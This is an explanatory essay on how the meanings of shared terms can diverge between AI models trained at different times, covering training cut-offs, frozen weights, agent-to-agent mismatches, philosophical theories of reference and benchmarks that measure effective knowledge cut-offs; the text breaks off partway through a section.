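# How the meaning of shared terms diverges between AI models trained at different times

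## What does it mean for a term to depend on when a model was trained?

A large language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train each model on text that ends at some date, and people then use the model for months or years, while companies rename products, people move to new jobs and regulators change definitions. A term depends on the date of training when two models apply it to different cases, or answer as though it named different things, because one model's training text ends earlier than the other's.

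Someone who talks to a single chatbot may notice that its usage is outdated and adjust for it. The difference is harder to spot when one model's output serves as another model's instruction, because both models write fluent English and the wording of a message does not show which year's usage it reflects.

### From training text to fixed weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing a language model. Developers first collect and clean the text, much of it from the internet. They then begin pre-training, the main training run, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the model makes a wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its internal units. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

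If the training text puts one person's name next to "the prime minister" many thousands of times, training adjusts the model's weights to favour that name. The model's use of the phrase consists of tendencies like this one. Nobody writes definitions of words like "minister" or "vaccine" into the model during training.

Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure called a tokeniser splits it into units called tokens. Developers build the tokeniser from a sample of text and choose the size of its vocabulary in advance. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches that size. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) used a version of this method to build a separate 16,000-token vocabulary for each language. A word that was common in the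 sample tends to get its own token, while a rare word, or one that came into use later, is split into several.

A tokeniser therefore has its own date, which can be years earlier than that of the training text. The small models in *One Model, Two Paths* (2026) used the tokeniser of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text that its makers described in 2024.

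Fine-tuning is a much smaller round of training that follows pre-training and teaches behaviour, policies or new facts. Developers may train the model on selected examples from one field, or reward some of its outputs and penalise others. This can directly change what a term covers. For example, a developer who penalises every answer that counts as "medical advice" has to decide which answers count, and training builds that decision into the model's weights.

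A model's training text, tokeniser and fine-tuning examples can each come from a different year. Developers usually give a single date, the stated cut-off, for the end of the training data. The effective cut-off, the date up to which a model's answers reflect events in a given subject, is often earlier. Models whose training data end at roughly the same date form a generation.

### What changes after release, and what does not

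A model's weights normally stay fixed after it is deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Its developer trains it on code up to a cut-off date, freezes the weights, evaluates the model and deploys it. Users then work with the unchanged model for months.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives three reasons why updates are rare: training infrastructure is expensive, new training can erase what earlier training achieved (catastrophic forgetting), and every update needs a new safety evaluation. Correcting a chatbot in conversation does not change its weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, when a product appears to remember its users, the software stores notes in a separate database and retrieves them when needed.

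Those notes reach the model through its context, the text it receives when used. The context includes the user's message, any standing instructions, documents retrieved by a search, and messages from other agents. The context of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, which Transformer equates to 25 novels. A frozen model can therefore answer a question about last week's election correctly if a search adds the result to its context.

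Context can greatly change a model's performance even when its weights stay the same. In Tablan and colleagues' banking tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 24.8% of single attempts without a memory and on 39.7% with a searchable store of lessons, which it had written after seeing the correct solutions to tasks it had failed. The researchers work for the company that makes the store, and the tasks tested procedures, so the gain is only weak evidence about how models use words. A lesson helps only while it is in the context, and without it the model's answer again depends on its weights.

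"Frozen" describes current practice, and developers update models in different ways. *Transformer* writes that developers must retrain a model on all the old data plus any new data, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes keeping large models current through repeated fine-tuning, without a second pre-training run. Both methods produce a new fixed set of weights.

Some researchers want models' weights to keep changing after training. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers a Google Research method, publicised in October 2026, in which a model periodically stops taking input and transfers what it encountered during use to its long-term weights. A November 2026 preprint reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.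 According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), no independent team had yet replicated the result. Both are research results and don't describe how the models now in service work.

An agent is an AI model set up to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or calling tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that nearly all the agents it covered rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Each family includes models released over several years, so agents that rely on the same family, or even come from the same vendor, may run on models trained at different times. Agents from different vendors may also run on exactly the same model.

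### Four kinds of mismatch

Suppose an older and a newer agent exchange messages, and something changed after the older agent's training text ended but before the newer agent's did. The change can take at least four forms. The examples in the table are invented.

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| A role has a new holder | "Send it to the head of procurement": the older agent writes to someone who left in spring. |
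| A new thing has a new name | "Move the files to Tarnwell": the storage service of that name opened after the older agent's training text ends. |
| An old name has a new bearer | "Pay the Corvane invoice": Corvane was a courier firm, and an insurer now trades under the name. |
| An old word has a new sense or threshold | "Hold every large transfer": the bank has lowered the limit for "large" from 10,000 to 5,000 euros. |

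Both agents use "the head of procurement" by the same rule, and one line of context naming the current holder corrects the error. (Whether the older agent's phrase refers to the new holder all along depends on the theory of reference, but the message goes to the wrong person regardless.) The older agent has no established use for "Tarnwell". It may discover this gap by searching for the name or asking about it, but it may also produce a plausible guess.

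"Corvane" is more dangerous because each agent already uses the name in a settled way, so neither has a reason to check its meaning. The new limit for "large" is probably the hardest of the four to catch. The agents agree on whether a transfer of 50 or 20,000 euros is large and disagree only between 5,000 and 10,000 euros, so an engineer who tries a few obvious cases will find nothing wrong.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. One agent sets policy and tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If the first applies the term to any concern and the second only to severe ones, the system misses real threats. If the readings are reversed, it flags routine cases. The example doesn't depend on when the models were trained, since fine-tuning or different instructions can produce the same difference between two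 copies of one model.

Documents from the same period can also define a term differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for risks that arise from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy, and notes in a footnote that the EU AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. So before attributing a mismatch between models to their training dates, one has to rule out other causes.

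### Being out of date and being path-dependent

In all four examples the older agent is out of date because its training data reflect an earlier state of the world and of usage. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured how much this lowers performance on eight tasks drawn from tweets, scientific articles, news and restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period at a time, kept the amount of data constant, and tested the resulting models on a fixed set from another period. The score was mostly F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Over five years, it fell by as much as 40 points for identifying a politician's party from a tweet and as little as 1 point for predicting a review's star rating.

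Not all of that loss comes from changes in how words are used. In the tweets, Republican messages outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the proportions had reversed, so a classifier trained on the older tweets could make errors just because the balance had changed. Luu and colleagues thought the two effects were hard to separate and did not try to. The figures also come from a small, old model tested alone, so they don't directly measure what happens when two models of different generations work together.

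An out-of-date agent's past shapes its present use of words, but that alone does not make the agent "path-dependent" as Page (2006) defines the term in *Path Dependence*. Page objected that the term had come to mean only that history matters. He reserved it for processes in which the order of past events affects the outcome, and used "phat dependence" for those in which the events matter but their order does not.

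His example of the latter is the Pólya process, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and returns it along with another of the same colour. Early draws can change the odds of all later ones, but two maroon draws and one brown leave the same mix of balls in the urn regardless of their order.

Two AI models are strictly path-dependent if they have received the same information in a different order and still differ. Supplying the text that an out-of-date model lacks, in training or in the context, can in principle close the gap. That fix is not available for path-dependent models, because each has already received everything the other has.

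The order of training data can affect a model because each training step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) could tell from the weights which of two data sources had come first in 92% of cases, after very short runs. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports order effects confined to a few grammatical patterns. Neither paper tested the meaning of words.

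Order can also matter among agents that adapt to one another. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) reviews signalling games in which, once one agent has adopted "glud" for a cuboid stone, the others must adopt the word too to interact successfully with that agent. Two frozen models can settle on a word this way only within their contexts. Most of the published evidence on language models and time concerns the simpler problem of models being out of date.

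### Disagreement as a number

Disagreement on a term is the share of cases in which two agents give opposite verdicts, such as when one accepts that a transfer is "large" and the other denies it. Agents can also answer that a case is unclear, so Schoenegger and colleagues compute the rate only over cases that both agents decide. If two agents see 100 transfers, both decide on 80 and they contradict each other on 4, the rate is 5%, whereas a count over all 100 would give 4%. This convention stops frequent abstention from lowering the rate. Abstentions then need a separate count, because an older agent that declines to judge anything about Tarnwell is of little use to its partner even though it never contradicts it.

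Disagreement differs from error, since two agents of the same old generation may agree perfectly and both be wrong. The error rates of two agents also don't determine how often they disagree. If one agent errs on 5% of yes-or-no cases and the other on 15%, they disagree on between 10% and 20% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. This is another reason why testing single models cannot replace testing pairs.

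Disagreement can also grow though neither agent changes. Schoenegger and colleagues note that contradictions may rise because the agents have changed or because the context has, and the second possibility is easy to work out. Divide the cases into those of a kind that already existed when the older agent's training text ended and those of a newer kind. Let n be the share of the newer kind, d_old the rate of disagreement on the familiar cases and d_new the rate on the newer ones. The overall rate is the weighted average:

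d = (1 − n)·d_old + n·d_new

As a hypothetical example, two agents might contradict each other on 2% of the older kind of case (d_old = 0.02) and 30% of the newer kind (d_new = 0.30). If one case in ten is of the newer kind, the overall rate is d = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. If four in ten are, it is d = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.132. Contradictions rise from 48 to 132 per thousand cases, although neither agent's weights nor its verdict on any given case has changed.

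With these numbers, every additional ten percentage points of newer cases add 2.8 points of disagreement. In their simulations, Schoenegger and colleagues allowed a pair to disagree in at most 5% of cases. A pair would exceed that limit once n passed about 0.107.

The formula treats d_old and d_new as constants, which favors the older agent, because d_new may well rise as the world moves further from that agent's training text. The choice of test cases matters as much. An auditor who keeps reusing the cases collected when the pair went into service holds n at its starting value, and will keep measuring the same low rate no matter how much the agents disagree on their current work.

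## Can a model refer to things newer than its training?

When an older model names last year's chief executive as the current one, its words may refer to the same things as everyone else's, and the answer may simply be false. Or the model may be applying a title or name to something other than what people now apply it to. A false answer needs a correction, but a difference in reference has to be resolved by defining the term. Philosophers argued about how to distinguish these cases long before language models existed, and several have recently applied those arguments to the models.

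### What fixes a word's reference

According to descriptivism, an older theory, a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. Someone with only false information about a person would then use that person's name to refer to somebody else, or to nobody. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against this theory, and Tyler Burge extended their arguments. Their position, semantic externalism, is that a word's reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history and how other speakers use it.

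Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the position with a logic student, Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which credits him with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only description he has of Peano fits Gödel. On Kripke's account, somebody once gave Peano his name, and others passed it on until it reached Luke through the sentence he read.

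Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they defer to people who can.

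*Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake* (Collins, 2011) retells Burge's best-known example, in which a speaker claims that many people have arthritis in the thigh. She is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. An internally identical double lives in a community that also applies the word to some ailments of the thigh, and the double's claim is true.

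Collins values externalism because it allows people of different periods to disagree. "Gold" refers to the same element today as it did a century ago, so a chemist today can contradict one from that time about what gold is. Not everyone accepts this for every word. Collins quotes the philosopher Joseph LaPorte, who holds that earlier speakers made no mistake when they called whales fish, and that the meaning of "fish" has changed since.

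### Text with a history

Sceptics often argue that language models cannot refer to things because they have no contact with the world. A text-only model has never seen or eaten an apple. It receives strings of symbols, and the arrangement of symbols does not determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt an example of Putnam's in which ants crawling through sand happen to leave tracks that look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks do not refer to Peano, and a sceptic would say the same of a model's output.

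Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke has had no more contact with Peano than a model has. Luke differs from the ants because the sentence he read came from people whose use of the name traces back to Peano. A model trained on that sentence has received text with the same history, which links the name to Peano whether or not the reader can discover it.

The dispute then depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument, but they note that models converse in ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language through a screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Izzy is a human being with wants of his own, including a wish to leave the chamber.

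They also accept a reviewer's suggestion that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training text comes from many, and that this could make it indeterminate what some of its words refer to. Training text also spans decades, so a word's reference can be indeterminate between its uses in different periods too.

### The right person and outdated facts

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a frozen model can still refer to the right person after its information about her goes out of date. In an invented example, Ilse Brandt was head of procurement until spring. An older agent writes that Ilse Brandt approves purchase orders, and a newer one writes that she doesn't. On the externalist account, both sentences are about Brandt, and the older agent's is false. A simple descriptivist might say that the older agent's "Ilse Brandt" means roughly "the head of procurement".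 Its sentence would then be true of her successor, and the two agents would not really disagree.

The agents contradict each other under either account, so counting their opposite verdicts can't show which account is right. But the externalist account gives a reason to try the simpler remedy first, which is to tell the older agent that Brandt has moved.

The same reasoning extends to some general terms. Collins describes an example from the legal scholar Michael Moore, in which the drafters of an organ-donation law identified death with the loss of consciousness, heartbeat and breathing. Doctors later learned to revive people in that state. On an externalist reading, the law's word "dead" never covered those patients, although the drafters would have applied it to them. Similarly, "dead" would have the same meaning in an older model that still used the drafters' criteria as in a newer one,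 but the older model would misclassify some patients.

A bank's "large transfer" is harder to treat this way, because a transfer has no underlying nature that makes it large. Perhaps both agents defer to the bank's current policy, as most people defer to botanists about which trees are beeches. Both would then mean the same thing by "large", and the older agent would be wrong about the policy. This only works if the agents can defer, which critics of externalism about language models deny.

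### Roles, reused names and changed communities

The phrase "the head of procurement" applies to whoever holds the post, so no chain of borrowing ties it to Brandt. Who it refers to depends on the date, and a frozen model's output has at least two candidate dates. If we use the date of the output, "the head of procurement is on leave" is about Brandt's successor, even when the model produces it from text about Brandt. If we use the date of the training text, the sentence is an old report about Brandt.

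When a person speaks, the time of speaking normally determines what their words refer to. Kripke also distinguished what a speaker's words refer to from whom the speaker has in mind. Someone who missed the announcement could use words that refer to the successor while having Brandt in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only the reference of a model's words and leave open whether the model itself refers to anyone. Until that question is answered, we can't use Kripke's distinction to say that the model "meant" Brandt.

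Gareth Evans described a different difficulty in 1973, which arises when a name passes to a new bearer. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island, and later speakers followed him. He intended to use it as his informants did, so an unbroken chain of borrowing leads back to the mainland. Yet the name now refers to the island, so an origin plus a chain of borrowing can't fully explain what a name refers to.

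Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. On this view, "Madagascar" referred to the island after Marco Polo because speakers' information came mostly from there. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply such externalist ideas to machines, using the example of a fictional credit-scoring program that learned from millions of cases scored by human assessors. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training.

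Under this principle, the older model's "Corvane" refers to the invented courier firm whose name an insurer took over, because the model's information comes from the courier. The newer model may have been trained on ten years of text about the courier and six months of text about the insurer. The courier could still dominate by volume, and then the newer model's "Corvane" would also refer to the courier, which is now the wrong firm. A later cut-off date therefore doesn't guarantee that a reused name has changed its reference. The principle also covers only information from training, so unless it is extended, an invoice in the context that plainly comes from the insurer has no effect on what the name refers to.

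Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name "Muhammad". If the name has no dominant source in the training text, it would have no reference. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, a model telling a different Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a strong objection to a rule that assigns each name one reference across all uses. A defender could apply the rule to each conversation separately, but would then have to count the context as a source.

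Burge also considered speakers who change communities without noticing. Suppose a woman is moved from Earth to Twin Earth while asleep and stays for years. On the first morning, her word "water" still refers to H₂O. Many externalists accept that it comes to refer to XYZ after she has lived long enough among people who drink, buy and discuss XYZ. Philosophers call this gradual change slow switching.

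A model in service for two years undergoes something similar, since the people around it gradually change how they use some names. If reference depends on where a speaker acquired a word, the model's words keep the reference they had in the community that produced its training text. If it depends on the community in which the speaker now takes part, the model's "Corvane" could come to refer to the insurer without any change to its weights. Burge's case doesn't show which view is right, because the woman both joins a new community and keeps learning from it, while a frozen model can join but can't keep learning.

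Slow switching also makes old notes unreliable. If an agent stores the note "Corvane always delivers on time" while Corvane is a courier, and retrieves it after the insurer has taken the name, the note will read as praise for the insurer.

### Names that the training text never contained

A model can't inherit the reference of "Tarnwell", an invented storage service, from its training text, because the service opened after the model's cut-off. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models only transmit what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* examines how far a model's words can refer if that view is right.

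They distinguish two ways an inscription, a particular written occurrence of a word, can refer. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the inscription has basic reference, which by definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word in a printed copy has derivative reference, because a causal chain links it to the biographer's original. Nobody needs to supervise the copying. If a page falls out of its binding into a faulty photocopier, the name in the accidental copies still refers to Shakespeare.

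Unlike a photocopier, a language model mostly produces new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name gets its reference from earlier uses, and the sentence gets its structure from the input. They argue that language models are sensitive more broadly to whether their data is intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish. On this account, a wholly new sentence can have derivative meaning even if the model has no beliefs.

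Their definition of a model's data includes the prompt as well as the training text. So when a user writes "Move the files to Tarnwell, our new storage service", a frozen model can get the name's reference from that message, much as Luke acquired "Peano" from one sentence. A name that wasn't in the training text is therefore no special problem for the theory if a person has put it in the prompt.

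Lederman and Mahowald use the term "novel reference problem" for the difficulty that arises when a model coins a name. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, sat on the Committee of Public Safety, grew increasingly paranoid and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably no one had ever used it for him. In a second task, for which they report no result, a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts, so the things named are also new.

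They consider several places where a human intention might still supply the reference:

- **Training on human feedback.** They expect that models without this training could also do the task, though they did not test it.
- **The developers' intentions.** A thermometer can display a temperature nobody has thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to score sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's text were meaningful.
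- **The user's intentions.** A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and in their judgement the answer would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader's intentions.** They think this the most promising option, but it would have to explain why the same string lacks meaning when the wind writes it in sand.

The user's intentions explain reference even less well when agents work together. An agent may call a temporary folder "bluebin" in a message to another agent, even though no person asked for a name or will ever read it. If the second agent's "bluebin" refers to the folder because the first agent's did, the chain of reference goes back to a model rather than a person.

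### From new names to beliefs and intentions

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They rely on interpretationism, roughly the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must be simple and predict what the system would do in other circumstances. A desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of a falling apple, because gravity is as simple and predicts more. A desire for coffee is a far simpler explanation of someone buying a cup than cell biology is.

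There is little evidence for the intention. The authors assume that models can do both tasks reliably and say that showing this would take much more work. The clues in their one transcript also don't clearly single out Robespierre. Louis de Saint-Just sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine with him, and Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Terror, wrote the most famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate. One could test the intention by stopping the answer after the first clue, asking who Marion Starlight is, and repeating this many times. If the replies were divided among several revolutionaries, the hypothesis that the model had already chosen Robespierre would predict its behaviour badly and so lose support by the interpretationist's own standard.

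Simpler software also coins names. A program that pseudonymises hospital records replaces each patient's name with a new code, such as "Patient 4471", which then refers to that patient. Few people would say the program intends anything. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that its designers meant the codes to stand for patients, whereas nobody designed a language model to name Robespierre "Marion Starlight". So their argument depends heavily on rejecting the appeal to developers' intentions, and the example of the two teams is a weak reason to reject it.

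Even granting that models succeed, how much the result supports intentions depends on one's confidence in interpretationism. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reader gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. If it is true, she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that models have intentions, and evidence of novel reference raises this to 0.7. If it is false, she keeps the chance at 0.1 whatever the evidence. Her overall probability rises from

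0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

to

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Lederman and Mahowald claim only that such evidence should raise one's confidence that models have intentions. It raises mine, but I still think models probably have none. Lederman and Mahowald add that beliefs and intentions would not make a model especially intelligent, since rabbits and spiders have them too.

### The case that the outputs mean nothing

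Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Their first example uses an ambiguous word. Sita mistakes a cricket bat in a window for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone around her assumes she means a cricket bat. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" means here.

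They then argue more generally that marks on paper have no meaning in themselves and that many conventions could govern any given word. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, so the speaker's intention must determine which variety she is speaking. The same applies to conventions that differ by year, which is how the problem arises for models of different generations.

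The intentions they require don't have to be conscious. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and what she means depends on which one leads her to speak. They deny that a model has anything equivalent, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) in every sentence. That is true only of the first step of processing. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, recalculates the vector at each layer using the surrounding text, so later vectors for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This removes one reason for denying that models have concepts, though it doesn't show that they have them.

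They also have a more general reason, which is that developers train models to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens tend to occur together. This inference is open to dispute, because learning to predict tokens may require a model to learn about more than the tokens themselves.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to Mandelkern and Linzen by quoting a condition that Kripke placed on his own theory. Someone who receives a name from another speaker must intend to use it with the same reference. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when calling the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model would have to intend to defer to a community's usage, and that contact with the community's text is not enough.

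Mandelkern and Linzen had already granted that such an intention may be necessary. They argue that the intention can't be demanding, because children refer successfully without a clear idea of a speech community, and they leave open whether models can have it. An externalist could also reply that the aardvark's owner breaks the chain by deciding on a new use. The example shows that a contrary decision prevents borrowing, but not what happens when a speaker continues the old use without deciding anything. Cappelen and Dever go further, holding that a theory of reference for machines should not require attitudes at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that most effects do not represent their causes.

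They must still explain why people learn so much from chatbots. They say readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text and assign it an "ersatz" meaning. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer useful. They accept photocopies as meaningful only because copying preserves what the original author meant, and they doubt that a model preserves it.

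If they are right, neither an older nor a newer model means anything, so the two cannot differ in meaning. The mismatch would be in the meanings readers assign to the outputs, and there may be no human reader when two agents communicate. One could still observe that the agents respond differently to the same transfers, and a behavioural test of agreement requires only that.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

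The examples so far rely on the assumption that a word's reference was definite when the older model's training text ended. The philosopher Mark Wilson questioned this kind of assumption in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), with a thought experiment about islanders who see an aeroplane for the first time. Collins treats the thought experiment as a problem for ordinary externalism.

In Jackman's version of the story (*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, 1999), every flying thing on the island is a bird and every bird flies. An islander, Edwin, calls them all "aves". He believes that all aves are living things and that only aves can fly. If he first sees an aeroplane in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands and turns out not to be alive, he concludes that some aves are not living things. If he first sees it parked on the ground, he denies that it is an ave, and when it takes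 off, he concludes that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he thinks he is using the word as he always has.

In both versions Edwin learns that the machine flies and that it is not alive, but in a different order. The outcome is therefore path-dependent in Page's strict sense. Past use of "ave" can't settle whether the word applies to the machine, because every bird the islanders ever named could fly.

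One possible answer is that the set of things "ave" applied to was indeterminate before the aeroplane arrived, and that Edwin's decision gave the word a sharper meaning. Jackman prefers temporal externalism, the view that later use can help determine what a word meant earlier. He supports it with a real example. Around 1820 naturalists introduced "Grant's zebra" for a zebra found in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe. They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into one another. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species.

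Jackman calls an extension settled at a moment if it is the same in every possible history that passes through that moment. If determinism is true, only one history is possible, and the extension of "Grant's zebra" was settled from the start, although nobody could have known it. If the future is open, the extension was not settled in 1820. Jackman holds that we can still say now that the term referred to the Kenyan zebra in 1820, because we know which history followed. He argues that this involves no backward causation. Clinton's re-election in 1996 likewise made a prediction from 1995 true without causing anything in 1995.

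Jackman defends temporal externalism, the view that the later use of a term helps fix what earlier speakers meant by it. He argues from the fact that people readily treat earlier speakers as talking about the same things as themselves. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, he observes that anyone who takes this habit at face value must either accept that future use helps fix meaning or deny that use fixes meaning at all. He acknowledges that many people find it hard to accept that what a naturalist meant in 1820 could depend on what other naturalists did in 1823. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) defends the narrower claim that temporal externalism can be true of some terms for natural kinds.

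In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, a reply to critics, Jackman restricts temporal externalism to changes of usage that people make for epistemic rather than pragmatic reasons, so not every change would reveal what a word always meant. A bank that lowers its threshold for a "large" transfer to 5,000 euros has probably made a practical choice and discovered nothing about transfers. In that case, the older agent's "large" would not have meant "over 5,000 euros" all along.

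A frozen model also differs from Edwin because its verdict on the aeroplane does not by itself carry over to the next conversation. Edwin's verdict becomes part of his later use of "ave", and his neighbours can learn it from him. Two copies of a frozen model could read about the aeroplane in different orders on the same day and classify it differently.

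## How do training data fix what a term means to a model?

A frozen model starts every conversation with the same tendencies for using a word, and most of them come from pre-training. Philosophers dispute whether these tendencies amount to a meaning, but experiments can show how they arise and how far they lag behind current usage. The experiments in this section test one model at a time, so they show the tendencies of an older or a newer model but not what happens when the two interact.

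### Learning a word from its neighbours

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to make the tokens that come next in the training text more probable. Suppose the text contains "Corvane lost my parcel" and "the Corvane driver" hundreds of times. To predict "parcel" and "driver" well, the model has to link "Corvane" with deliveries, even if no sentence states that Corvane is a courier firm. The same link shapes what the model later writes about Corvane.

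In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared how models associate years with verb tenses against simple counts of their training text. They gave the models the opening "In 1960 there", replacing 1960 with many other years, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb coming next ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The past tense is more probable for early years. The first year for which it is less probable is the model's "associative current year", because the model completes sentences as though that year were the present.

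Researchers counted which verb tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training data for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2 is pre-trained in two stages, first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller curated mix. The tense switched from past to future at 2020 in the first stage's data and at 2024 in the second's. The larger of two OLMo 2 models switched at 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second, and the smaller one switched at 2021 and 2023. So the year a model treats as the present roughly follows from the tenses people used with each year in its training data.

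People keep writing about an event for years, in follow-up reports, encyclopaedia articles and passing mentions. A collection that ends in December contains almost a year of writing about January's events but only a few weeks' worth about November's. It therefore has few texts about the newest events, and most of those were written before anyone knew how things would turn out. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, found a similar pattern in newly coined Korean words. At a model's cut-off, words up to one year old had appeared in a median of 6 documents in their corpora, and words at least five years old in a median of 14.

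In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) found that language models predicted text less well the longer after the end of their training data it was written, and that using a larger model did not solve the problem. Luu and colleagues ran classification tests the same year and found that the size of the loss depends heavily on the task. More recent work tries to determine when a given model's knowledge ends.

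### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Users can learn from a model's stated cut-off how late its training text runs, but not how much of that text dates from the final months. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) is a test that estimates a model's effective cut-off from its answers alone. The researchers extracted about 8,400 candidate questions from news stories of 2021 to 2025. They then selected 1,713 by hand, roughly seven for each week, whose answers nobody could reliably have known in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer.

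In date order, the scores form a noisy series, and an algorithm called PELT looks for dates at which their average shifts. It chooses the set of breaks that minimises

(spread of the scores within each segment, summed) + β × (number of breaks),

where β is a penalty that prevents the algorithm from adding a break for every lucky guess. Because it doesn't assume a single break, it can find several partial cut-offs in one model. These are the results for five of the models:

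| Model | Developer's stated cut-off | Cut-off the model gives when asked | Measured breaks | Refusals after the last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | autumn 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |

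Asking a model for its cut-off date is a poor way to find out how recent its knowledge is. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years earlier than the point where its measured scores dropped. The developer's stated cut-off can also mislead, since for the same model it was ten months later than the drop.

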